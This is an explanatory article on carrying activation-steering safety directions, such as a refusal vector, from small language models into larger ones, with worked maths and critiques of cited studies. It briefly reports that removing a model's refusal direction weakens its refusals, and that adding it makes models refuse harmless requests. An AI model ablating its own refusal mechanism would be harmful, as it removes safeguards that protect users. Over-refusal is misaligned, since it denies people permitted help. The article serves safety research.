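# Transferring safety interventions from small to large language models

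## What does it mean to transfer an intervention from a small model to a large one?

Transferring a safety intervention means finding a change that makes a small language model's answers safer, then converting that change and applying it to a larger model. The change acts on the numbers a model computes while it processes text, and the larger model otherwise stays as its developer released it. Suppose a team has an open model with 8 billion parameters and a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) that makes the model refuse harmful requests more often when added to its internal state. The team also runs a model with 70 billion parameters from the same developer and wants the same effect there without repeating the search.

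### Weights and activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a contribution from the current token and the ones before it, and adds that contribution to the vector. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write the step as

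hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the vector at layer l and Fₗ is what the layer computes. After the last layer the model turns the vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that a model holds for one token after a given layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports steering experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 Meta model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine what each F computes. Training sets them, and they are the same for every text, whereas activations exist only while the model runs on a particular text.

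An intervention changes a model's activations during a run without changing its weights. Simple addition seems a natural way to do this because every layer already adds a vector to a running total. Later layers therefore process a vector added from outside much as they process one from an earlier layer.

### The steering direction

To find such a vector, a researcher picks a layer and collects activations from two groups of texts, one that shows the behaviour (refusing, say) and one that does not. The steering direction is the difference between the two averages:

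v = mean(h | behaviour) − mean(h | no behaviour)

To use it, the researcher adds it to each new activation h at that layer:

h′ = h + a · v/|v|

Here |v| is the length of v, so v/|v| has length 1, and a is the strength. A negative value of a pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Three refusals gave the activations (5, 2), (6, 3) and (7, 1), with mean (6, 2), and three ordinary answers gave (2, −1), (3, −3) and (4, −2), with mean (3, −2). The difference between the means is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so v/|v| = (0.6, 0.8). If a new request produces the activation (2, 0), steering at strength 5 moves it to (5, 4), among the refusals or slightly past them, and steering at strength −5 moves it to (−1, −4).

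A probe is a linear detector that multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed coefficient and adds the products to give a score. A score above some threshold means the concept is probably present. With coefficients (0.6, 0.8), the three refusals above score between 4.6 and 6.0 and the three answers between −0.6 and 0.8, so a threshold of 2.7 separates them. The new activation scores 1.2 before steering and 6.2 after.

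Two papers gave this technique its present form. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built pairs of examples from multiple-choice questions. Both examples in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The two texts differ in a single token, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of the effect of topic and wording. They averaged these differences into a vector and added it at every token after the user's prompt. Llama-2-13B-Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that one direction per model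 controls refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Removing that direction weakened refusal, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests.

Strengths from different papers are not comparable. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference v, so their strength of 1 would be 5 in the example above. Even when researchers scale the direction to length 1, the useful strength varies widely. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered Gemma-2-9B (Google) at strength 100 and Llama-3-8B (Meta) at 2.5. The team with the 70-billion-parameter model therefore has to choose a new strength, however it obtains the direction.

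### How reliable steering is within one model

A transferred direction should not be held to a higher standard than a direction computed in the model it steers, and even the latter is less reliable than average results suggest. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that steering often moves answers in the opposite direction from the one intended. They also warned that some apparent successes may depend on quirks of the prompt template.

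Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause. They computed vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 training examples for each, and tested each vector on 500 further questions. For each question, they subtracted the model's raw score for the opposite answer from its score for the answer that shows the behaviour, and checked whether steering increased the difference. On average it did, but the difference fell for about a third of all questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

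Their explanation is that v is an average of many individual differences, so it represents them well if they point roughly the same way, but few of them may share its direction if they scatter. Braun and colleagues measured this agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. When the individual differences agreed more closely with v, effects tended to be larger and reversals fewer. Behaviours whose two groups of activations overlapped along v were also harder to steer. These results all come from multiple-choice questions put to one model.

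In one of their side results, seven wordings of the training prompts produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well. Joad and colleagues saw something similar with refusal. They extracted 11 directions from different kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, typically with similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and some pairs close to right angles, and all of them raised refusals of both harmful and benign requests. So a converted direction could work well without being close to the one extracted from the larger model itself, and measuring the angle between the two does not settle whether the transfer succeeded. A higher refusal rate on harmful requests is also weak evidence of success unless we know how the refusal rate on harmless requests changed.

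The problem persists in newer models. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) put a misleading hint into each question and tried to steer three models towards mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, where the share of answers that mentioned the hint rose by 26 percentage points on one set of questions and by 6 on another. The effect depended much more on which set the steering vector was applied to than on which set it came from.

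The evidence conflicts on whether steering has less effect in larger models. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest effect on refusal shrank from the 7-billion to the 13-billion to the 70-billion-parameter model. The paper fits an exponential curve with three free constants to these three models, so the fit describes the decline but doesn't support predictions for other sizes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found the reverse in the Pythia family, where the average effect on simple one-word completions roughly tripled between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The two papers studied different behaviours and size ranges, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

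Ali and colleagues also found at all three sizes that steering towards refusal has less effect than steering away from it. They guess that safety training has already pushed chat models most of the way towards refusing. The figures from Panickssery and colleagues, a gain of 0.08 against a loss of 0.22, fit that guess. This is a problem for the team in the opening case, which wants to steer towards refusal. If its converted direction has little effect in the 70-billion-parameter model, the conversion may have failed, or the model may be hard to steer further towards refusal. The team can tell which by computing a native direction, one found in the large model itself, and comparing the two.

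### Why leave the weights alone, and why start small?

Despite its record, steering has practical advantages over retraining. A team can restore the original model by no longer adding the vector, and can adjust the vector's strength from one conversation to the next. Steering also takes less compute. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector for Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with ten minutes on two processors to fine-tune the model (train its weights further) on 1,000 examples. The memory saved matters more than the time, because making a steering vector requires only ordinary runs of the model, without the backward passes that training uses to adjust weights.

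A team can also combine steering with fine-tuning. For three of the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues tested, steering moved a fine-tuned model further in both directions than fine-tuning had alone. But adding the refusal vector to the fine-tuned model lowered its refusal score. High steering strengths also degrade the text, which limits how much steering a team can use.

The usual reasons for starting on a small model, some better than others, are that search takes less compute, researchers have full access to the model, and there is a better supply of examples.

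The strongest reason to start with a small model is that searching for an intervention takes less computation. Panickssery and colleagues tested steering at every layer, at two strengths, on 50 questions for each of seven behaviours. For the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model, that came to 22,400 steered answers. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about nine times as much computation per answer as an 8-billion-parameter one, and it has more layers to try. Small models can also help predict which concepts will steer well in a larger model. Billa's method applies a model's final readout, the step that turns a vector into next-token probabilities, to activations from earlier layers and counts how often the right word already has the highest probability. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter model predicted how strongly the same concepts would steer in Llama-8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85,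 where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Predictions within a single model were only slightly better, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. However, the concepts were facts with one-word answers, and safety behaviours may not follow the same pattern.

A small open model runs on modest hardware, and a researcher can inspect every layer of it, which is part of what Bello and colleagues mean when they describe small models as a sandbox for studying larger ones. But this access is a weaker reason to start small than it sounds. Steering the large model still requires changing its activations, and converting a direction requires reading them too, so starting small doesn't help a team that can reach the large model only through a chat window.

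Computing a difference of means requires activations from both safe and unsafe answers, and a well-aligned large model may almost never produce unsafe ones. A less thoroughly trained small model produces them more readily. This matters when the examples have to be the model's own answers, but much less when the researcher writes both answers and has the model read them, as in contrastive activation addition. Nguyen and colleagues found that vectors from templated text had about the same effect as vectors from a model's own reasoning.

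Transfer may also be unnecessary. If about 150 pairs of examples are enough for a stable vector, as Braun found for most of the 36 behaviours, and making one takes minutes, the team could compute the vector in the large model itself. Transfer could then be worthwhile only where the search for an intervention is long, or where suitable examples exist only for the small model.

### Why the vector cannot simply be copied

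The first obstacle is that activations in the two models may have different lengths. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers and one in Llama-2-7B-Chat has 4,096, so a vector from one model cannot be added to a vector from the other. Activation lengths usually also differ between models of different sizes from the same developer.

Padding the shorter vector with zeros would not help, because the two models' coordinates do not correspond. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in it makes the first number in one model's activations represent the same thing as the first number in another's. In the two-number example, suppose a second model behaves identically but its activations are rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) in the first model is (−y, x) in the second. Refusals now average (−2, 6) and ordinary answers (2, 3), which makes the native direction (−4, 3). The copied direction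 (3, 4) has the right length but is perpendicular to the native one, so adding it at any strength does not move an activation along the direction from ordinary answers to refusals.

Layers in different models do not correspond by number. Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Ali and colleagues found that the best layer for refusal was about 40% of the way through the model. When Billa steered factual completions in Gemma-2-2B, steering at the middle layer had little or no effect, and steering near the end worked best.

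The team needs a transfer map, a function fitted to predict the large model's activations from the small model's on the same text. The small model, where the direction originates, is called the source model, and the large one is called the target model. The direction that the map produces is called a transported direction.

Transfer is of interest for more than saving computation. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a stronger model behaves well under guidance from a weaker one. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI made this a research topic in 2023 by training large models on labels from small ones. A transported direction would be a different kind of guidance, applied to the stronger model's activations without retraining. Experiments can show whether a direction found in a small model, once converted, changes a larger model's behaviour as intended, how it compares with a native direction, and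 between which models it works.

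## How is a direction carried into the larger model?

A team that has found a steering direction in a source model carries it into the target model in seven steps:

1. Run the same texts through both models.
2. For each text, record the source activation at one layer and the target activation at another.
3. Fit the transfer map to these pairs.
4. Multiply the steering direction by the map.
5. Rescale the result to length 1.
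6. Try several strengths on the target model and pick one.
7. Add the direction, at that strength, to the target's activations whenever the model runs.

The steering direction enters only at step 4, so one map can convert any number of directions found at the same source layer.

### Fitting the map

The map has the form

h_T ≈ A h_S + b

where h_S is the source activation and h_T the target activation for the same text. A is a matrix with one row for each number in the target activation and one column for each number in the source activation, and b is a constant vector, the offset. Between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 2,304 and 3,584 numbers, A has about 8.3 million entries.

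Suppose the source model's activations have two numbers and the target's have three. One text gives (0, 0) in the source and (5, 0, 0) in the target, so b = (5, 0, 0). A second text gives (1, 0) and (6, 0, 1), and a third gives (0, 1) and (5, 2, 1). Subtracting b from the last two target activations leaves (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), which are the columns of A. The rows of A are therefore (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1).

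Real activations never fit a linear map exactly, so the usual choice is the A and b with the smallest total squared error over all the texts. To find them, subtract each model's average activation from all its activations and write the results as the columns of two matrices, H_S and H_T. The least-squares solution is

A = H_T H_Sᵀ (H_S H_Sᵀ)⁻¹

b = mean(h_T) − A · mean(h_S)

The inverse doesn't exist if there are fewer texts than numbers in a source activation. Infinitely many matrices then fit the data perfectly, and something has to select one. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, replace the inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which selects the matrix with the smallest entries overall. Ridge regression instead adds a penalty λ times the sum of the squared entries of A, which gives

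A = H_T H_Sᵀ (H_S H_Sᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit their maps this way and choose λ by the prediction error on 3,200 texts that they kept out of the fit.

The penalty makes the map more stable, but it also shrinks some directions more than others. Ridge regression has the same effect as scaling a direction's part along each principal component of the source activations (one of the perpendicular directions along which they vary most) by s/(s + λ), then applying the least-squares map. Here s is the component's sum of squares over the fitting texts. With λ = 1, a component with s = 9 keeps 90% of its size and one with s = 0.25 keeps 20%, so a steering direction with equal parts along the two, (1, 1), is mapped as if it were (0.9, 0.2). A direction along which the fitting texts hardly vary is therefore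 mostly removed.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, a study of models that call software tools, make this selection explicit. They had only 1,024 texts for each fit, so they first reduced each model's activations to their main principal components and then ran ridge regression between the two reduced sets. Their map is

A = P_T C P_Sᵀ

The matrices apply from right to left. P_Sᵀ turns a source activation into its component scores, C predicts the target's scores from those, and P_T turns the predicted scores into a full target activation. Tests on a further 512 texts compared 32, 64, 128 and 256 components. All three model pairs did best with 256, the largest number tested, so a larger number might have done better.

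The reduction to 256 source components discards much of the direction before conversion. Bonás and colleagues report that the components keep 59% of the direction's squared length for Ministral-3-8B (from Mistral), 42% for Llama-3.1-8B and 24% for Qwen3.5-9B (from Alibaba). A random direction among 4,096 dimensions would keep about 6%. The Qwen direction kept the smallest share of the three but had the largest effect on its target, so the share kept is a poor guide to whether the converted direction will steer.

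Bello and colleagues trained A and b by gradient descent instead of computing them with a formula, making four passes over ten million tokens. Each run took about 200 minutes on one Nvidia Grace Hopper chip. Other methods constrain the map. An orthogonal Procrustes map, which Sadeghi and Becker use as a control, can rotate activations but cannot stretch some directions more than others. According to Sadeghi and Becker, the method in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) trains two maps at the same time, one from each model to the other, so that each undoes the other.

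### Why the offset drops out

Let h₁ and h₀ be the two average activations whose difference is the steering direction v. Mapping both into the target and subtracting gives

(A h₁ + b) − (A h₀ + b) = A(h₁ − h₀) = Av

The offset moves both averages by the same amount, so it doesn't change their difference. In the example, suppose refusals average (2, 1) in the source model and ordinary answers average (1, 2), so v = (1, −1). The map sends these averages to (7, 2, 3) and (6, 4, 3), and their difference is (1, −2, 0), which equals Av.

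Bonás and colleagues drop the offset. So do Sadeghi and Becker, who give essentially this proof. But Bello and colleagues print the converted direction as Av plus the offset. In the example, that gives (6, −2, 0), which points 45 degrees away from (1, −2, 0).

Adding the offset also means that reversing the source direction no longer reverses the converted one. −v becomes (4, 2, 0), which is 45 degrees from (6, −2, 0) instead of 180. The offset also makes the converted direction depend on the length of v, which should affect only the strength. Doubling the length of v shrinks the error from 45 degrees to 34, because the offset stays the same while the rest of the result doubles.

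Bello and colleagues give no reason for adding the offset. It may be an error in the written formula that was absent from their experiments, or it may have been small compared with Av. Their converted directions did steer the larger model, which would be surprising if the offset had been large. Anyone who reuses the method should leave the offset out.

Huang and colleagues avoid the question by fitting a map with no offset, but this can bring the same error back. If each activation were a single number, and source values 1, 2 and 3 corresponded to target values 11, 12 and 13, a fit with an offset of 10 would have a slope of 1. Without an offset, the best slope would be 74/14, or about 5.3, because the slope would also have to account for the constant. In many dimensions, this can add a multiple of the missing offset to the converted direction. Subtracting each model's average activation before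 fitting prevents this.

### Directions the map cannot reach

Av is always a combination of the columns of A. In the example, the columns are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), and all their combinations lie in one plane through the origin of a three-dimensional space. The direction (−2, −1, 2) is perpendicular to both columns, so no source direction maps to it or to any vector with a component along it.

Suppose the target's native direction is (−1, −3, 2), which is the sum of (1, −2, 0) and (−2, −1, 2). At best, a source direction can supply only the first part, which has a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the native direction. Increasing the strength lengthens the first part but doesn't add the second.

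The same limit holds at full size. A map from Gemma-2-2B reaches at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma-2-9B. The 256-component maps of Bonás and colleagues reach 256 dimensions of their targets. A small model therefore cannot supply every direction in a larger one.

How much this matters depends on the behaviour. Joad and colleagues' results on refusal showed that quite different vectors can steer the same model equally well, so an intervention may work even if part of the native direction is missing. The limit is more serious if the large model represents a distinction that the small one does not represent at all, for instance between two kinds of deception, because the missing direction may then be the one the team needs.

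Bello and colleagues describe a possible way around the limit, but did not train it because of the computation involved. It would predict one target layer from all the source layers together, using a separate matrix for each source layer. A team would need a steering direction at every source layer, and would convert each one and add up the results. In the Gemma case, the source layers would supply 26 × 2,304 numbers, in principle more than enough to cover the target's 3,584 dimensions. But neighbouring layers hold much of the same information, because each layer only adds to the output of the one before, so the real gain is uncertain.

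### Which text to fit the map on

The quality of the map depends on the texts used to fit it, which in published work range from encyclopaedia sentences to examples of the behaviour itself. Bello and colleagues fit maps for base models on the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and for chat models they replace a third of it with logged conversations. Sadeghi and Becker use 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia articles, each once in full and once cut in half.

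General text is plentiful, and using it makes the test fair because the map was not fitted on text about the concept it must carry. The drawback is that the map fits worse on text about the concept. Sadeghi and Becker measured R², the share of the variation in the target's activations that the map predicts, at 0.48 to 0.70 on new neutral text but only 0.13 to 0.47 on texts about truthfulness and sentiment. They acknowledge that the map may weaken a converted direction's effect, even where the two models represent the concept in similar ways.

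Bonás and colleagues fit the map on benign requests that involve tools, which resemble the harmful requests in format but not in purpose. The fit uses no harmful prompts or safety labels, so a team can build the map without collecting unsafe answers from the large model. But benign requests may produce little variation along a direction that separates safe from unsafe behaviour, and a ridge or principal-component map weakens or removes directions with little variation.

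Huang and colleagues treat the concept's own contrast pairs as the natural choice for fitting the map, because they align the two models best on that concept. But if there are fewer texts than numbers in a source activation, the least-squares map will normally reproduce every target activation in the set exactly. Because the steering direction is an average of differences between the pairs' activations, the converted direction then equals the native direction, whether or not the two models represent anything in a similar way. There are usually fewer texts than numbers. For example, 250 pairs, the number that Braun and colleagues used, give 500 activations, while an activation of Llama-2-7B-Chat has 4,096 numbers.

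When the map is fitted on the concept's own examples, the transfer can look perfect without testing anything. It also saves no work, because the team has already run through the large model everything it needs to compute the direction there directly. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem in a second set of experiments, where they fit the map on one concept's examples and use it to convert another concept's direction.

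The choice of token positions also affects which models a team can connect. Bello and colleagues require both models to share a tokenizer, so that they split a text at the same places and every token yields a pair of activations. Sadeghi and Becker record only the activation at the last token of each text. By then both models have processed the same words, even if they split them differently, so this method can map between model families, but it yields only one pair per text.

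### Which layers to connect

Bello and colleagues recommend connecting layers at a similar relative depth, reasoning that early, middle and late layers do different work. Applying this rule requires only the number of layers in each model. Their own maps depart from the rule, since all of them connect layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, about three quarters of the way through its 26 layers, to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, about halfway through its 42. In the refusal experiment, they first tried native directions at several layers and strengths, and built the map only after finding a layer that worked in each model.

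Sadeghi and Becker chose a relative depth of 0.44 before running any experiments, which meant layer 14 of 32 in two models and layer 21 of 48 in the third. They later tested detection at ten depths, and the results supported this choice. In every model, the chosen layer scored within 0.004 of the best one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not repeat the transfer experiments at other depths.

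Bonás and colleagues choose a layer separately in each model. They train a probe at every layer to predict whether the model is about to propose an unsafe tool call, using the activation at the last token of the request. They keep the layer where the probe has the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on unsafe responses and its accuracy on other responses.

| Pair | Source layer | Target layer |
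|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 18 of 32 | 40 of 64 |
| Ministral-3, 8B to 14B | 21 of 34 | 20 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B to 70B | 26 of 32 | 78 of 80 |

Bonás and colleagues count layers from zero, so only one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama comes after the intervention. A change this late acts almost directly on the choice of the next word. They point out that the layer where a probe best detects a behaviour may not be the layer where steering changes it most.

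A probe also needs examples of both safe and unsafe responses, and safe models produce few unsafe ones. In the data for choosing a layer, only 2 of Qwen3.5-9B's 2,560 responses contained an unsafe call, and both came from the same group of related scenarios. The probe's balanced accuracy of 97% is therefore weak evidence about layer 18, because half of the score depends on those two responses.

### Setting the strength

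The length of a converted direction carries little information, because ridge regression shrinks it and activations differ in scale between models. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, activations had a typical length of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Sadeghi and Becker therefore rescale the converted direction to length 1 and choose the strength again on the target model, as Bonás and colleagues do.

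Bonás and colleagues measure the strength in units of the target's ordinary variation along the direction. The change to an activation is

h′ = h + a · σ · d

where d is the converted direction at length 1 and a is the strength. To compute σ, they project the activations from the benign fitting texts onto d and find the median. They then take each projection's distance from that median and multiply the median distance by 1.4826, which makes σ roughly a standard deviation if the projections follow a bell curve. For projections of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7, the median is 2, the distances are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 5, and σ is about 1.5. The single extreme value has almost no influence, and a strength of 2 adds a vector of length 3.

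They test six magnitudes of the strength a, from 0.25 to 8, each with both signs. A strength is acceptable only if it lowers accuracy on legitimate tool tasks by no more than five percentage points and raises the rate of each fault, such as malformed or truncated output, by no more than five points. Among the acceptable strengths, they choose the smallest whose benefit is within one standard error of the best. For the Llama pair, this gave 4 and −4.

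One reason to bring in a direction from a smaller model is that the large model lacks unsafe examples, but this also makes it hard to choose a steering strength. In 340 trials without a safety instruction, Qwen3.5-27B proposed none of the unsafe calls that steering was supposed to reduce. No strength could lower that count, so the rule left the model unsteered against unsafe calls.

Sadeghi and Becker choose the steering strength by its side effects. They steer the model on 200 neutral sentences and measure how much this changes the next-word probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. They then compare converted and native directions at the strengths that produce the same small divergence. Otherwise, one direction could appear stronger only because it disturbs the model more. Equal disturbance on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee equal disturbance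 on the task, though, so a team deploying an intervention still has to check the steered model's answers.

Studies also differ in where they add the vector. Bonás and colleagues add it at every token of the prompt and the answer. Sadeghi and Becker start at the last token of the prompt. A strength chosen for one method may not work for the other.

### What access each step needs

The team has to read the target's activations for some steps and change them for others.

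| Step | What the team needs from the target model |
|---|---|
| Record paired activations | Activations at the chosen layer on the fitting texts |
| Fit the map, convert and rescale the direction | Nothing further |
| Choose a layer by relative depth | The number of layers |
| Choose a layer with a probe | Activations at every layer, with answers labelled as safe or unsafe |
| Choose a strength | The ability to change activations during generation, and a way to judge the answers |
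| Apply the direction | The ability to change activations whenever the model runs |

A developer could offer all of this through an interface without releasing the weights, for example by returning activations on request and accepting a vector to add at a given layer.

Choosing the layer with a probe weakens the case for transfer, because the probe requires the target's activations and labels for its answers, which are enough to compute a native direction. Bonás and colleagues compute one for each target as a comparison. Their experiments can show that a converted direction works, but a team hoping to avoid collecting unsafe answers from the large model would have to choose the layer another way, such as by relative depth.

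### Linear and nonlinear maps

With a linear map, adding v to a source activation always shifts the mapped activation by Av. With a nonlinear map, the shift depends on the starting activation. If the map squares a single number, for example, adding 1 to a source value of 1 raises the target value by 3 (from 1 to 4), but adding 1 to a source value of 3 raises it by 7 (from 9 to 16). A team using a nonlinear map would have to either recompute the shift for each activation, which means running the small model alongside the large one, or settle for an average.

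A nonlinear map can fit better where the relationship between two models is nonlinear. Bello and colleagues mention concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) that mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder and reported mixed or negative results for affine maps (linear maps with an offset). An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an activation into another vector, and a decoder, which is trained to recover the original activation from that vector.

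Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertSteer*, also use autoencoders, but their encoder and decoder are each a single affine layer, so the map is affine. Their search for the direction is nonlinear. They label examples by whether they belong to a field such as medicine, then train a classifier on the source model's activations that can draw curved boundaries between the two groups. They measure which changes to an activation most alter the classifier's output, use the result to refine the classifier, and repeat. They steer with the direction that has the greatest influence on the output. In one test on medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.6% unsteered, 42.6% when steered with a difference of means, and 53.6% with the direction from the nonlinear search.

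The conversion step is harder to justify. Wang and colleagues train the autoencoder only to recover the source model's activations, without using the target's. The encoded vector has as many dimensions as a target activation, but training does not favour the rotation that matches the target's coordinates. Rotating every encoded vector and having the decoder undo the rotation would recover the source activations equally well, yet every converted direction would point somewhere else in the target. As printed in the paper, the converted direction also includes the encoder's offset.

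If the two models' activations have the same length, the method skips the encoder and copies the direction across unchanged. It did this in the medical test above, where the direction came from a medical version of Llama-3-8B. Copying may work there because the two models are closely related.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless report gains where the encoder was necessary. A direction from the same medical model raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three medical benchmarks from 49.7 to 54.0. They used a small development set to choose how many layers to steer, from one to ten, and which of nine strengths to use. With up to 90 combinations, some vectors may help for reasons unrelated to the source model's medical knowledge. Tuning random vectors over the same settings would show how much of the gain those reasons explain.

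They also make an unusual choice of layers, steering the pairs whose activations share the least information after encoding, on the theory that the target model most lacks the source model's knowledge there. But low shared information may equally mean that the encoder has failed to align the two layers. In that case, the method applies the converted direction exactly where it is least trustworthy.

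Wang and colleagues transfer from a specialist model to a general one, or from a larger general model to a smaller one, such as from Qwen2.5-14B to Gemma-2-2B. In the second case, the encoder maps activations to vectors with fewer dimensions, so it can reach every direction in the target but must merge some directions that were distinct in the source. Because the source is the more knowledgeable model in both cases, their results provide little evidence about whether a weaker model can steer a stronger one.

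## Why should two models share directions, and which pairs do?

A linear map can carry a steering direction between two models only if their activations are related in a regular way. Training does not optimize for such a relation, but Bello and colleagues offer a reason why it might arise anyway. Their linear representation transferability hypothesis is that, if two models share a tokenizer and learn from the same data, a single linear map with an offset will approximately predict the activations at some layer of one model from those at some layer of the other, on any text similar to their training data.

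### Two views of one set of features

The argument starts from the idea that an activation is a sum of features, which are directions that each stand for something in the text, such as a topic or a language. Any one text activates only a few of them. Bello and colleagues suppose that models trained on similar data draw on a single list of features, in a shared space with more dimensions than either model's activations. Let u be the sum of the features that a text activates, each multiplied by its strength. Each model then holds its own compressed copy of u:

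h_S = M_S u + b_S

h_T = M_T u + b_T

M_S and M_T are matrices specific to the two models, and b_S and b_T are constants. Working back from h_S to u and then forward to h_T gives

h_T = M_T M_S⁺ (h_S − b_S) + b_T

where M_S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M_S. The transfer map is therefore A = M_T M_S⁺, which Bello and colleagues write as A = P_Tᵀ(P_Sᵀ)⁺. If refusing adds a vector r to u, it adds M_S r to the source activation and M_T r to the target activation, and A should turn M_S r into M_T r.

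Many values of u produce the same h_S, because the shared space has more dimensions than the source model. The pseudo-inverse picks the shortest of them, which may be the wrong one. Suppose u has four numbers, the source model keeps (u₁, u₂) and the target keeps (2u₁, u₂, u₃). The formula gives a map with rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which predicts the target's first two numbers exactly but always predicts 0 for the third. The hypothesis holds exactly only if the target keeps nothing that the source discards, and a larger target presumably keeps more. This may be why Bello and colleagues claim only an approximate relation.

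A map fitted to real activations can do better than the formula, but even a map that fits well can also mix in features that merely occur together in the fitting texts. If u₃ happens to equal u₁ in all of those texts, least squares will predict the target's third number from u₁, and the last row of the map becomes (1, 0). The source direction (1, 0) then converts to (2, 0, 1) instead of (2, 0, 0). If u₁ stood for harmful intent and u₃ for blunt wording, steering with the converted direction would push the large model towards treating every request as both harmful and blunt.

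### What breaks if the assumptions fail

If two models have different tokenizers, the activations at a given position no longer correspond to the same piece of text. This makes it harder to fit a map between the models' activations, though the models may still share features. Bello and colleagues call the mismatch a major obstacle to transfer between model families. Sadeghi and Becker avoid it by pairing only the activations at the end of each text.

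Differences in training data are a more serious problem. A small model that saw almost no Latvian has no useful Latvian feature, and a map cannot convert a direction the source model lacks. The same would apply to a safety concept that only the larger model has learned.

The derivation also assumes that the same features are active, with the same strengths, at the two layers the map connects. If the small model represents a request as harmful by its mapped layer, but the large model does so only several layers after its own, no map between those two layers can transfer that feature correctly.

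Differences in how strongly two models represent features can also prevent a linear map from matching those features, because a model represents more features than it has dimensions and their directions overlap. Suppose three features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the source model. The target represents the first two in the same way but the third twice as strongly, at (2, 2). A linear map that leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged must also leave (1, 1) unchanged, so no linear map can match all three features.

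### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis: as models improve, they converge on the same representation of the world, whatever their architecture, because they all learn about the same world. If they are right, shared training data is much less important. Huang and colleagues appeal to this hypothesis in the title of their transfer study.

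Convergence of this kind doesn't guarantee a linear map. Suppose one model places three texts at 1, 2 and 4 along some line and another places them at 1, 4 and 16. The order of the texts and each text's nearest neighbour are the same in both models, yet no linear map with an offset converts the first set of positions into the second. Convergence that comes as models improve also helps least when the source is a small model, which has presumably converged least.

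Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), who successfully transfer features between models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, still think it unlikely that every feature is a direction or that all good models share every feature. They cite work on features that no single direction captures, and defend the weaker claim that models trained on the same data have many features in common.

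### The evidence from feature dictionaries

Bello and colleagues tested their hypothesis directly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and people can often recognise what a direction represents. The dictionary, called the decoder matrix, has one row per feature.

They took dictionaries of 16,384 features for layer 20 of both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and used least squares to find the matrix that best turned the 9B rows into the 2B rows. The error (the square root of the sum of all squared differences) was about 114. They judged this small for a matrix with almost 38 million entries, and random matrices of the same shape gave much larger errors. They call the result strong evidence that the two sets of features are linearly related.

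A calculation that they do not make suggests otherwise. Suppose every row has length 1, a common convention that Chen and colleagues follow for the dictionaries they train. The squared entries of the 2B matrix then add up to 16,384, and the matrix has a norm of 128. A least-squares fit with 3,584 predictors and 16,384 rows explains 3,584/16,384, or 21.9%, of that sum even if the two dictionaries have nothing to do with each other. The error left over is

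128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113

The reported error of 114 means that the fit explains 20.7% of the variance, which is about as good as chance. The average error per entry, about 0.019, is small in absolute terms but almost as large as a typical entry, which is about 0.021.

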